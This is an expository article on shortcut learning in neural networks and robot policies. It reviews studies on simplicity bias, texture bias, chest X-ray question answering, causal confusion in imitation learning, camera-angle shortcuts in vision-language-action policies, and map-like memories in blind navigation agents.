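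Which cues are easy to learn depends on the network. In the star-and-moon pictures, the network learned a rule that combines the object's height and left-right position, neither of which gives the answer alone, instead of learning shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) returned to collages of digits and photographs and shifted networks from relying on one half towards relying on the other by changing only the function that each unit applies to its input. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports networks that use the photographs. Simplicity bias is therefore a strong default that designers can alter, though they first have to know which cue they want the network to use.

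### Equal scores, different behaviour

Some differences between networks come from chance alone. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on the same-source test. Such a procedure has no way to select the one that behaves as intended elsewhere.

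They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it (trained them further on a narrower task) on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

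| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

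A shortcut favoured by the data should appear in every retrained network, whereas the faults produced by an underspecified procedure can vary with the random numbers used in training. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of the language model BERT that judged how similar two sentences were, and all of them agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the models differed in how far they associated professions with men or women, and the correlation between those associations and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Testing one trained copy therefore can't establish how another will behave, just as Fitzpatrick's tests could not establish how Beer's 1996 agent worked.

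### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about shortcuts in image classifiers is that they recognise objects by surface texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs) on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched one of the two objects, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, while 77.9% of ResNet-50's matched the texture. Training the same architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%. This shows that the architecture can learn to use shape, although ordinary ImageNet training does little to encourage this.

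Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). In the 2018 images, the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole image. The textures also contained outlines and colours. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

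Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They disrupted overall shape by cutting photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. In other versions, they smoothed away texture or removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
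|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, by their own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference could explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which might confuse a network for reasons other than the loss of shape.

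Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both studies in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They point out that a ratio of shape to texture answers doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, since 8% and 2% correct give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. On the 2018 images, ordinary networks choosing among all their usual categories named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Kim and colleagues made separate images for each cue, using objects that people could recognise from that cue alone, and scored networks by how high they ranked the right category. On this test, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, newer networks trained on much larger datasets, preferred shape.

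Tests that present shape and texture in separate images show which cues a network can use, while tests that put them in conflict show which one it follows when both are present. A network could be equally good at using both cues and still follow texture whenever they disagree. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a new set of conflict images and again found that standard networks mostly followed texture, while those that also learned from language followed shape more often. ImageNet networks do use shape, but there is good evidence that the older ones relied on small-scale detail much more than people do.

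### Chest X-rays and questions about images

Medical images contain many possible shortcuts. *RoentMod* lists markers that identify a hospital or ward, signs of the patient's age and sex, and devices such as pacemakers. Models that answer written questions about images can also use the question itself as a shortcut.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. It kept each question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In some swaps, the finding in question was present in both patients or absent in both. In others, it was present in only one, so the right answer changed. The first kind of swap is a control, like swapping a circle for an equally wide diamond, because it changes the image without changing the right answer.

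The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, regardless of the image. Four systems used the image, but when the correct answer changed, they repeated their original answer in about half of the cases they had first got right. Gemma-4-26B, for example, changed its answer in 54% of those cases. It also changed 22% of its answers in the control, so only about 31 percentage points of the change were attributable to the finding rather than the patient.

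A language model given no images scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, higher than two of the systems that received images. It scored 91.8% on a subset in which every finding was present, where always answering yes would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

General-purpose models have shown similar weaknesses. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described images they had not been given. This is stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against the models, because it shows that text alone is often enough to pass, but a model may still use the image when it has one. Some of the accuracy they kept also comes from lucky guesses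 on multiple-choice questions.

Editing the image is a better test of how a model uses it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) altered images to contradict what is usually true. On counting questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the original images to 15.1% on the edited ones, where 84.5% of its answers gave the usual number instead of the visible one. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.1% to 19.5%. GPT-5 did better on edited industrial images than on the originals (85.1% against 72.6%), so the edits did not simply spoil the images. Stronger models had replaced these two by late 2026, so the results are useful as evidence of a failure to test for, not as a measure of the current state of the art.

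### What carries over from evolved agents

As with evolved agents, a deep network's score doesn't show which cue it uses, because the score depends only on the system's output. Researchers have to separate the cues to find out. Fitzpatrick's wide circles, the elephant-skinned cat and the swapped X-ray are all versions of this test.

Evolution and gradient descent may arrive at a particular shortcut for different reasons. A genetic algorithm makes random changes and keeps those that score well, while gradient descent computes how each connection affects the loss. Evolution has no exact counterpart to the shrinking corrections that stop a network from learning its second cue. Width was probably easy for Beer's agents because they could detect it with two rays and a threshold, so the results of Shah and colleagues don't explain that case.

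Large networks are harder to examine than small evolved agents. Beer's agent has 14 neurons, so an experimenter can perturb each one at every stage of a trial. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters. Experimenters can still test its behaviour, but they can't practically examine its units one by one. The agent's world was also small enough for Fitzpatrick to test every width that mattered, whereas nobody can test every photograph that matters.

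Pretraining, the broad training that comes before a particular task, also makes shortcuts harder to find. An evolved controller starts from random numbers, so any shortcut it learned must have worked in its own trials, and measuring the test objects is a good way to find possible shortcuts. A pretrained network brings in associations from data the tester may never have seen. GPT-5, for example, didn't need a counting test of ordinary animals to learn how many legs a dog has.

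An image classifier also can't move to get a better view. Nolfi's robot told a wall from a cylinder by moving until the two gave different readings, but a classifier has only the picture it receives. It therefore has no direct strategy that depends on movement, and a cue that is weak in the picture stays weak. Classifiers are also easier to test because they don't move. The experimenter can change the picture and compare the answers without wondering whether the change disrupted the steering, which was a constant problem with Beer's agents. Trained robots both see and move, so testing them raises the same problem.

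### Whether scale and varied data remove shortcuts

The case for scale starts from the fact that a shortcut has exceptions. A small collection may show cows only on grass, but a large one will include cows on beaches and roads. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why even rare exceptions can matter. They treat learning as a search for the rule p that gives the shortest description of N labelled examples:

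total cost = L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that result from the rule predicting less well than the best possible rule.

Suppose grass predicts "cow" correctly in 99% of images, and the animal's shape does so in all of them. The grass rule then needs about 0.08 extra bits per image to encode its errors. If the shape rule takes 8,000 more bits to describe, the grass rule gives the shorter total description for small collections, and the shape rule does so above about 100,000 images. Pretraining should lower this threshold, because a network that already has the parts of a shape rule needs fewer additional bits to learn it.

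Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified handwritten digits as below or above 5, with colour as a simple but unreliable cue. As the training data increased, the networks switched from colour to shape at close to the amount the theory predicted. The results of D'Amour and colleagues also suggest that scale helps, since the larger BiT model more than doubled the accuracy of ResNet-50 on pixelated images and on objects in unusual settings. CLIP, which learned from a large collection of captioned images, came closest to people in the comparison by Burgert and colleagues.

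More data removed a simple shortcut in the first experiment, but the same theory predicts that it can also make things worse by introducing a complicated one. In a second version of the digit task, each image had a watermark that, together with the digit, predicted the label better than the digit alone. The watermarks were hard to learn because there were many of them, and they were useless for images from a new source. Networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had enough examples to learn them.

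Some accidental associations also persist in larger models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Tülu 3 language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. In those examples, for instance, the phrase "Write a Python function" happened to go with answers that had no introductory sentence. The smallest model picked up such patterns most consistently, but all three learned them. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), some models got worse at predicting students' grades from a mixture of useful and misleading facts as they reasoned for longer, while others improved or stayed much the same.

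Each side is right about some shortcuts. A larger collection helps when it contains enough exceptions to penalise the shortcut. Without exceptions, D(p) is zero for the shortcut, so no value of N will favour the intended rule. Millions more photographs of ordinary dogs would only strengthen the association between dogs and four legs, and a model that answers "four" without counting would keep getting them right. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argued in 2020 that systematic biases survive in very large datasets.

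Deliberately adding exceptions is more promising. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading associations that affected vision-language models and fine-tuned models on artificial images in which some of these associations did not hold. The models then did better on associations left out of the fine-tuning, but their overall performance fell, presumably because some of the cues they had learned to rely on less were right most of the time.

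## Shortcut cues in learned robot policies

Trained robots, like evolved ones, change what they sense by moving, but they usually learn differently. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to produce the same actions. Roboticists call a network that turns observations into actions a policy.

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats each moment of a demonstration as a separate example, made of an observation oₜ and the demonstrator's action aₜ. Training looks for the policy π with the lowest loss

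L(π) = (1/N) Σₜ ℓ(π(oₜ), aₜ),

where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's. A fitness function scores what happens when the agent acts. This loss only compares actions in situations that the demonstrator got into, so a policy can have a very low loss and still fail once it controls the robot.

### Causal confusion

A demonstrator's actions correlate with many things that don't cause them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so nothing triggers the braking. The same network would drive well if it were trained with the dashboard masked.

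A hypothetical example shows how well a policy can score on recordings by using such a cue. Suppose the driver brakes for 2 seconds in every 20 and the camera takes ten pictures a second. The driver starts or stops braking at only 2 of every 200 pictures, so a policy that repeats the driver's last action is right 99% of the time. A policy that watches the road and is right 97% of the time scores worse on the recordings. But when the first policy drives, it repeats its own last action, so a car that sets off without braking never brakes. An evolutionary run would soon eliminate that policy, because a car that never brakes scores badly. Imitation can therefore produce a kind of shortcut that selection on behaviour would remove.

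De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by displaying the previous action on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

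*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which a policy trained by imitation learns to repeat the previous action. Memory helped evolved robots in mazes, but it can harm this kind of policy because a record of the past usually reveals the last action.

The remedy in the 2019 paper was to train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works. The loss on the recordings can't identify that subset, so the researchers either ran the policies and compared their rewards, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagreed most. The method works best when the input divides into a few separate features, which a camera image doesn't.

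Shortcut cues can also come from the scene. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee-making robot whose cup is always beside a bowl during training. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

### Two datasets and two cameras

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. It usually builds on a pretrained vision-language model. VLA policies need many demonstrations, so developers combine datasets from different places, which can also lead the policies to learn shortcuts.

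One example uses two datasets, each with a single instruction. In the first, the left camera films a robot putting a tissue bag on a plate. In the second, the right camera films it putting a snack bag on the plate. Both bags are always on the table.

| Camera | Instruction | In the training data? | A policy that follows the instruction takes | A policy that follows the camera takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
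| left | tissue bag | yes | tissue bag | tissue bag |
| right | snack bag | yes | snack bag | snack bag |
| left | snack bag | no | snack bag | tissue bag |
| right | tissue bag | no | tissue bag | snack bag |

Only the last two rows, which are cue-conflict tests, tell the two policies apart.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on a real arm with π0, a VLA policy already trained on large robot datasets. After 20 further demonstrations of each task, π0 completed the instructed task in only 20% of the cue-conflict trials, and often took the bag associated with the camera.

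They measure the link between the task u and the camera angle v by normalised mutual information, 2I(u; v)/(H(u) + H(v)), where H is entropy in bits. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera angles, and in which task and angle are independent within each dataset, it equals

4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of task and angle within the two datasets. In the example nothing varies within a dataset, so C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each dataset had four tasks and four angles, all equally common, C would be 8 and the measure would fall to 1/3.

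Despite that fall, the camera provides exactly one bit of information about the task in both cases, because it reveals which dataset an example came from. With eight tasks, however, one bit only narrows the choice to four, so a policy that ignores the instruction can no longer fit the data.

The datasets must overlap for the camera to carry less information about the task. Xing and colleagues created this overlap by adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. If the four combinations of camera and object are equally common, the camera's information about the task drops from 1 bit to 0.5, and the normalised measure drops from 1 to 0.4. Success in the cue-conflict trials rose to 75%, and the robot no longer took the wrong bag.

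This might not have worked, because a policy could still fit every demonstration with the rule "go by the camera unless the instruction names the third object". Following the instruction every time was apparently easier for the network to learn, but that might not be true of a different network.

### Fragmented training data

Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, has over a million episodes. Xing and colleagues argue that it resembles the two-camera example. They studied 27 of its sub-datasets, which different groups collected with their own robots, rooms and cameras.

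To measure variety, they used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers of length 1, so that similar images have similar lists. The diversity of a sub-dataset is

1 / average of exp(−t‖x − y‖²),

where the average runs over pairs of images x and y, and t was usually 20. A set of identical images scores 1, and a set divided evenly among n completely different scenes scores about n, so the measure roughly counts distinct scenes. Applying the same formula to pairs from different sub-datasets gives their disparity.

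Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than the usual photograph collections. Even DROID, whose collectors aimed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. Most sub-datasets had fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks overlapped between sub-datasets. When the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a cola can instead. The spoon task came from one sub-dataset and the can from another, so the policies had presumably matched the scene to the wrong sub-dataset. The study doesn't identify which visual features caused this.

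The controlled experiments used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks. In training, some tasks were filmed from one range of camera angles and the rest from another, and the ranges were swapped for the test. The shortcut degree is the average score given by people who watched videos of the trials: 1 if the robot clearly did the task that had been paired with the camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

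Widening each range of angles or moving the ranges closer together lowered the shortcut degree for all three policies tested. Adding tasks to each half helped the two policies that receive instructions, but not the one that takes only images as input. As the data improved, the policies first stopped doing the wrong task and only later succeeded at the right one, so the success rate alone would not have shown the first improvement.

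More variety can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten, giving each of the ten tasks its own angle, one policy's success in the swapped test fell to zero. The angle carries 1 bit of information about the task when there are two angles, but 3.3 bits when there are ten, which is enough to identify the task completely.

Editing existing recordings takes less work than collecting new ones. Artificially generating each camera's view from the other camera's view reduced the shortcut degree of π0 on the real arm from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised its success rate from 20% to 55%. In a similar experiment with a banana and a watermelon, pasting each fruit into the other's scenes lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to about 0.25. These real-robot results come from ten trials per condition.

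### Altered versions of LIBERO

The ordinary LIBERO test has 40 tasks, and policies usually train on about 50 demonstrations of each. Several policies now succeed in 97% to 99% of trials, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that some reach these scores without pretraining on robot data. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test reuses the training tasks, with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice, so a policy can pass by repeating what it has memorised.

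Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 10,030 variants for *LIBERO-Plus*, each changing one kind of thing. The variants move the camera up to twice as far away or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, start the arm in a different pose, reword the instruction, change the lighting or textures, degrade the image, or add and displace objects. The table gives success rates for π0, OpenVLA-OFT, and OpenVLA-OFT after further training on 20,000 varied demonstrations. The last column gives results for a newer policy, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), that describes movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed coordinates.

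| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | Newer policy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 66.0% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% |

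π0 scored 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.6% on the unaltered tasks. Training with more variation nearly removed the weakness to camera changes but helped much less with changes to the starting pose.

A drop in this table doesn't prove that a policy uses a shortcut, since an unfamiliar pose may make the task harder. A small drop doesn't prove understanding either, because a policy that ignores instructions will always look robust to rewording. OpenVLA-OFT copes well with reworded instructions, but when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, its success on one group of tasks barely changed, apparently because the scene was enough to identify the task. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to fetch the original object.

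Zhou and colleagues found that policies with over 90% success fell to 0% when the researchers moved objects further or changed the task. Only π0.5, the successor to π0, did better, keeping 38% success on one group of tasks when objects were moved. The robots reached for where the target used to be. They also grasped at empty space after the researchers removed the target, and made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. The last two findings are weaker evidence because no action would have been correct and no demonstration had shown the robots what to do.

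A camera on the robot's wrist protects against some of these changes. With the fixed camera blacked out, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of an object depends on the hand's position, not the fixed camera's. Evolved robots gained a similar advantage by moving to where their sensors were most useful.

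Even on the altered tasks, a policy may score well with little generalisation. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a policy that looks up its actions. It stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, finds the 13 most similar to the present one, and averages what the demonstrators did next, with more weight on closer matches. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO trials and on 82.4% of 420 sampled LIBERO-Plus variants. Only two of nine public VLA policies did better on those variants, and the best of them, π0.5, scored 85.5%. SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, scored 82.2% on LIBERO but 27.9% on the variants.

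Without the instruction, the look-up's success rate on LIBERO fell by 27 points, to about 65%. LIBERO also requires little memory, since a version of the look-up that compared only the current images, among demonstrations of the instructed task, reached 88.7%. A score of 80% on LIBERO-Plus is therefore weak evidence that a policy does anything more sophisticated than look up demonstrations. These results don't prove that VLA policies work this way, although Grachev and colleagues found that the policies' actions stay close to the demonstrated ones.

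### Training the cue out

Whether a policy takes a shortcut depends on the model as well as the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLA policies on the same two LIBERO tasks, with each task filmed from a different angle, then swapped the angles for the test. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. Some policies took the shortcut almost every time, while others never did. Replacing only SmolVLA's vision-language model changed its behaviour.

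To see where the cue takes effect, they compared the network's internal states in a swapped trial with its average states in the two training combinations. Their measure, the action margin, is

m = (distance to the state for the instructed task − distance to the state for the camera's task) / distance between those two states.

A positive value means the network is closer to the state that goes with the camera. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera separation, m had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate, and calculating m requires no robot trials.

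They then blocked the flow of information from the image to the action part of the network, one layer at a time, and measured how m changed. Image information pushed the action states towards the camera's task in the early layers of every network they examined. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction pushed them back in later layers, but in π0 this correction was weak.

Task scrubbing, a remedy for such shortcuts, adds a small classifier that is trained to identify the task from the image features. At the same time, the visual part of the network learns to make the classifier fail. This keeps the image features changing, so the instruction becomes the more stable cue to the task.

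| Policy | Success with swapped cameras | Shortcut rate | Success with training combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

The result for π0.5 is an average over three training runs, and in one of them the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. The developers of π0.5 had assembled its original training data with unusual care, but further training on just two confounded tasks made it rely entirely on a shortcut.

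After scrubbing, a simple model trained on the image features could still predict which task they came from. The cue was still in the network, but it no longer affected the policy's actions. Similarly, Fitzpatrick found width signals in neurons that had little effect on his agent's choice. Directly penalising attention to the image worked less well, leaving π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%.

The figures probably overstate the benefit of scrubbing a little, because Gerigk and colleagues chose its strength partly by its effect on the swapped test. The method also needs task labels, and they tried it only with pairs of tasks. Scrubbing worked on a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or right. One policy had taken a shortcut in every swapped trial, using the cup's colour and a towel in the background as its cue. After scrubbing, the policy succeeded in all of them.

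*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, DILL. It trains one encoder to give the same output for a clip whatever the camera, lighting or background, and a second to capture exactly those conditions. The policy learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few moments, and to keep its representation of the present separate from the second encoder's output. In a swapped-camera test, success rose from 0% to 58% and the shortcut degree fell from 0.73 to 0.05. Training the ordinary policy on the same varied images barely helped (2% and 0.69). A variant that didn't predict the future did just as well at avoiding the shortcut, so the separation seems to matter more than the prediction.

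Among policies without a wrist camera, DILL had the highest average success on LIBERO-Plus when the camera, lighting, background or image quality changed. It scored 69.1%, 11.4 points above the next best, a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Over all seven kinds of change, however, DILL scored 50.8% and the same version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 55.8%. With reworded instructions DILL scored only 2.9%, perhaps because it had learned to depend on the exact wording. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% over all 10,030 variants for a policy called ABot-M0, with no extra training on altered scenes. DILL is good evidence that training can remove a visual shortcut, but not that doing so makes a policy robust in general.

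### An instruction-and-scene test

Researchers can test for a shortcut cue without access to the network by recording whether, in each trial, the robot did the instructed task, the task that went with the suspected cue, or neither. The object the robot first tries to grasp is the best evidence, because every later observation depends on that movement.

1. **Keep the scene and change the instruction.** Ask for another object that is already on the table and that the policy can fetch in its usual scene. If the robot fetches the old object, the scene is deciding the task. Rewording the old instruction, or deleting it, can't show this as clearly.

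2. **Keep the instruction and change the scene.** Exchange the target with another object. If the hand goes to the target's old place, position is the cue. As a control, move only objects that don't matter to the task.

3. **Change the camera and the background separately.** Give each task the camera angle that went with a different task in training, with the background unchanged, then do the reverse. Test them together as well, because cues can add up. On the real robot, SmolVLA never followed the cup's colour alone, but it took the shortcut in 27.5% of swapped trials when the towel was also part of the cue.

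A policy can fail when the camera angle is swapped simply because it has never done the task from that angle, rather than because it relies on the angle as a shortcut. Testing it from a neutral angle, one not paired with any task in training, helps to distinguish these two causes.

| With a neutral camera angle | With the other task's camera angle | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| does the instructed task | does the instructed task | The camera angle is not a cue. |
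| does the instructed task | does the other task | The camera angle is a shortcut cue. |
| fails | does the other task | It is a shortcut cue, and new angles are also difficult. |
| fails | fails without doing the other task | New angles are difficult, and there is no sign of a shortcut. |

The ordinary policy in the study by Kim and colleagues fits the third row. It succeeded in 68% of trials with the training combinations and 22% with an angle halfway between the two ranges. With the ranges swapped, it never succeeded and mostly did the other task. SmolVLA before scrubbing looks more like the fourth row, since it usually failed with swapped cameras but never took the shortcut.

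A shortcut can go unnoticed in a small number of trials. A policy that uses a shortcut in 14% of trials has about a 5% chance of not using it in any of 20 trials.

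## When trained agents form internal models of their world

A robot arm in the LIBERO tasks can see nearly everything it needs, so its network gains little from storing anything. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained to cross unfamiliar houses without seeing them, a task in which memory is much more useful.

### Navigating without sight

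Each simulated agent starts somewhere in a 3D copy of a real house and has to reach a point given as coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It senses only its own movement, which gives its position and heading relative to the start. It has no camera or touch sensor. The controller is an LSTM with no part designed for mapping, and it is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for getting closer to the goal and for arriving.

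In houses they had not been trained in, the blind agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 95.1% of trials. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, did so in 94.0%. But the blind agents took longer routes. Their path efficiency (the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failures counting as zero) was 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for the agent with the camera. A hand-written rule of heading straight for the goal and following any wall in the way had a path efficiency of only 46%, even with outside help in choosing which way to turn at each wall.

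Wijmans and colleagues then trained a separate network to draw the floor plan from the LSTM's final state, for places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The predicted and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% using the states of an untrained LSTM taken along the same paths. This baseline is needed because the drawing network can predict much of a plan from what houses have in common. For instance, when an agent had followed one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

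To test whether the memory was usable, they copied an agent's final LSTM state into a second agent, trained to use such memories, and placed the second agent at the original starting point. It took shortcuts and reached an efficiency of 85.0%, a gain of 22 points. About 13 points is a fairer estimate of the memory's contribution, because second agents given an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, scored about that much lower than those given a real one. The memory was just as useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, which would be surprising if it held only a list of movements.

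These tests supply three kinds of evidence. The decoded floor plan shows that the information is present. The transplant comes close to showing that changing the information changes what the agent does, although the agent whose behaviour changed was not the one that had formed the memory. The return journey shows that the information supports a new task, since the first agent had not been trained to return.

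### What made memory pay

Nolfi's reactive robot could resolve an ambiguous reading by moving, because its next readings would differ. When a blind agent walks into a wall, its position and readings stay the same, so a reactive agent would push against the wall until time ran out. Detecting the collision requires comparing two successive positions, and the LSTM evidently did this. A simple classifier given the LSTM's state could identify with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision. Its accuracy was still 96% when it used only 10 of the LSTM's 3,072 neurons.

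Offloading is not much help either. The reactive robots in the branching maze could store their route in their position because they sensed the walls and the maze always branched in the same way. A blind agent knows its exact position, but in a new house it can't use this to work out where the walls are. When Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents could use their position to tell which way to go. They memorised the shortest routes and succeeded in 100% of trials in that house and 0% elsewhere. So memory was useful because the blind agents couldn't sense the walls from a distance and the walls were different in every house.

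A trained agent almost never succeeded when it could remember only the present reading, and its performance kept improving as its memory was extended to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. This is a harsh test for an agent trained with its full memory, but agents trained with a 256-step limit also performed worse than the originals.

The agent's memory preserved its past positions less well when they belonged to a detour that had led nowhere, which helps explain the second agent's shortcuts. Wijmans and colleagues did not find conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that maps form only when the task has no easier solution. That fits the evolved robots, but it is still a conjecture, because the agents with cameras might have maps in a form that the drawing network couldn't read.

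### A theorem about agents with many goals

Finding maps in one set of agents doesn't show whether other agents could do as well without them. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent that is competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves. The result is partly a reply to Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. A version with a fourth author is titled *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

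The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that there are at least two actions and that their outcome probabilities do not change over time. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

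The proof extracts the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose s is standing in front of a sticky door, a is a push, and the door opens with probability 0.7. The robot's goal has two branches. If it first moves left, the door must open at most r times in the next ten pushes. If it first moves right, the door must open more than r times. For r = 6, the right branch succeeds with probability 0.65, so a perfect robot goes right. For r = 7, the left branch succeeds with probability 0.62, so it goes left. An observer who sees only these first moves can conclude that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

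With more pushes the range gets narrower. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an outcome with P = 0.5, this gives the following limits.

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

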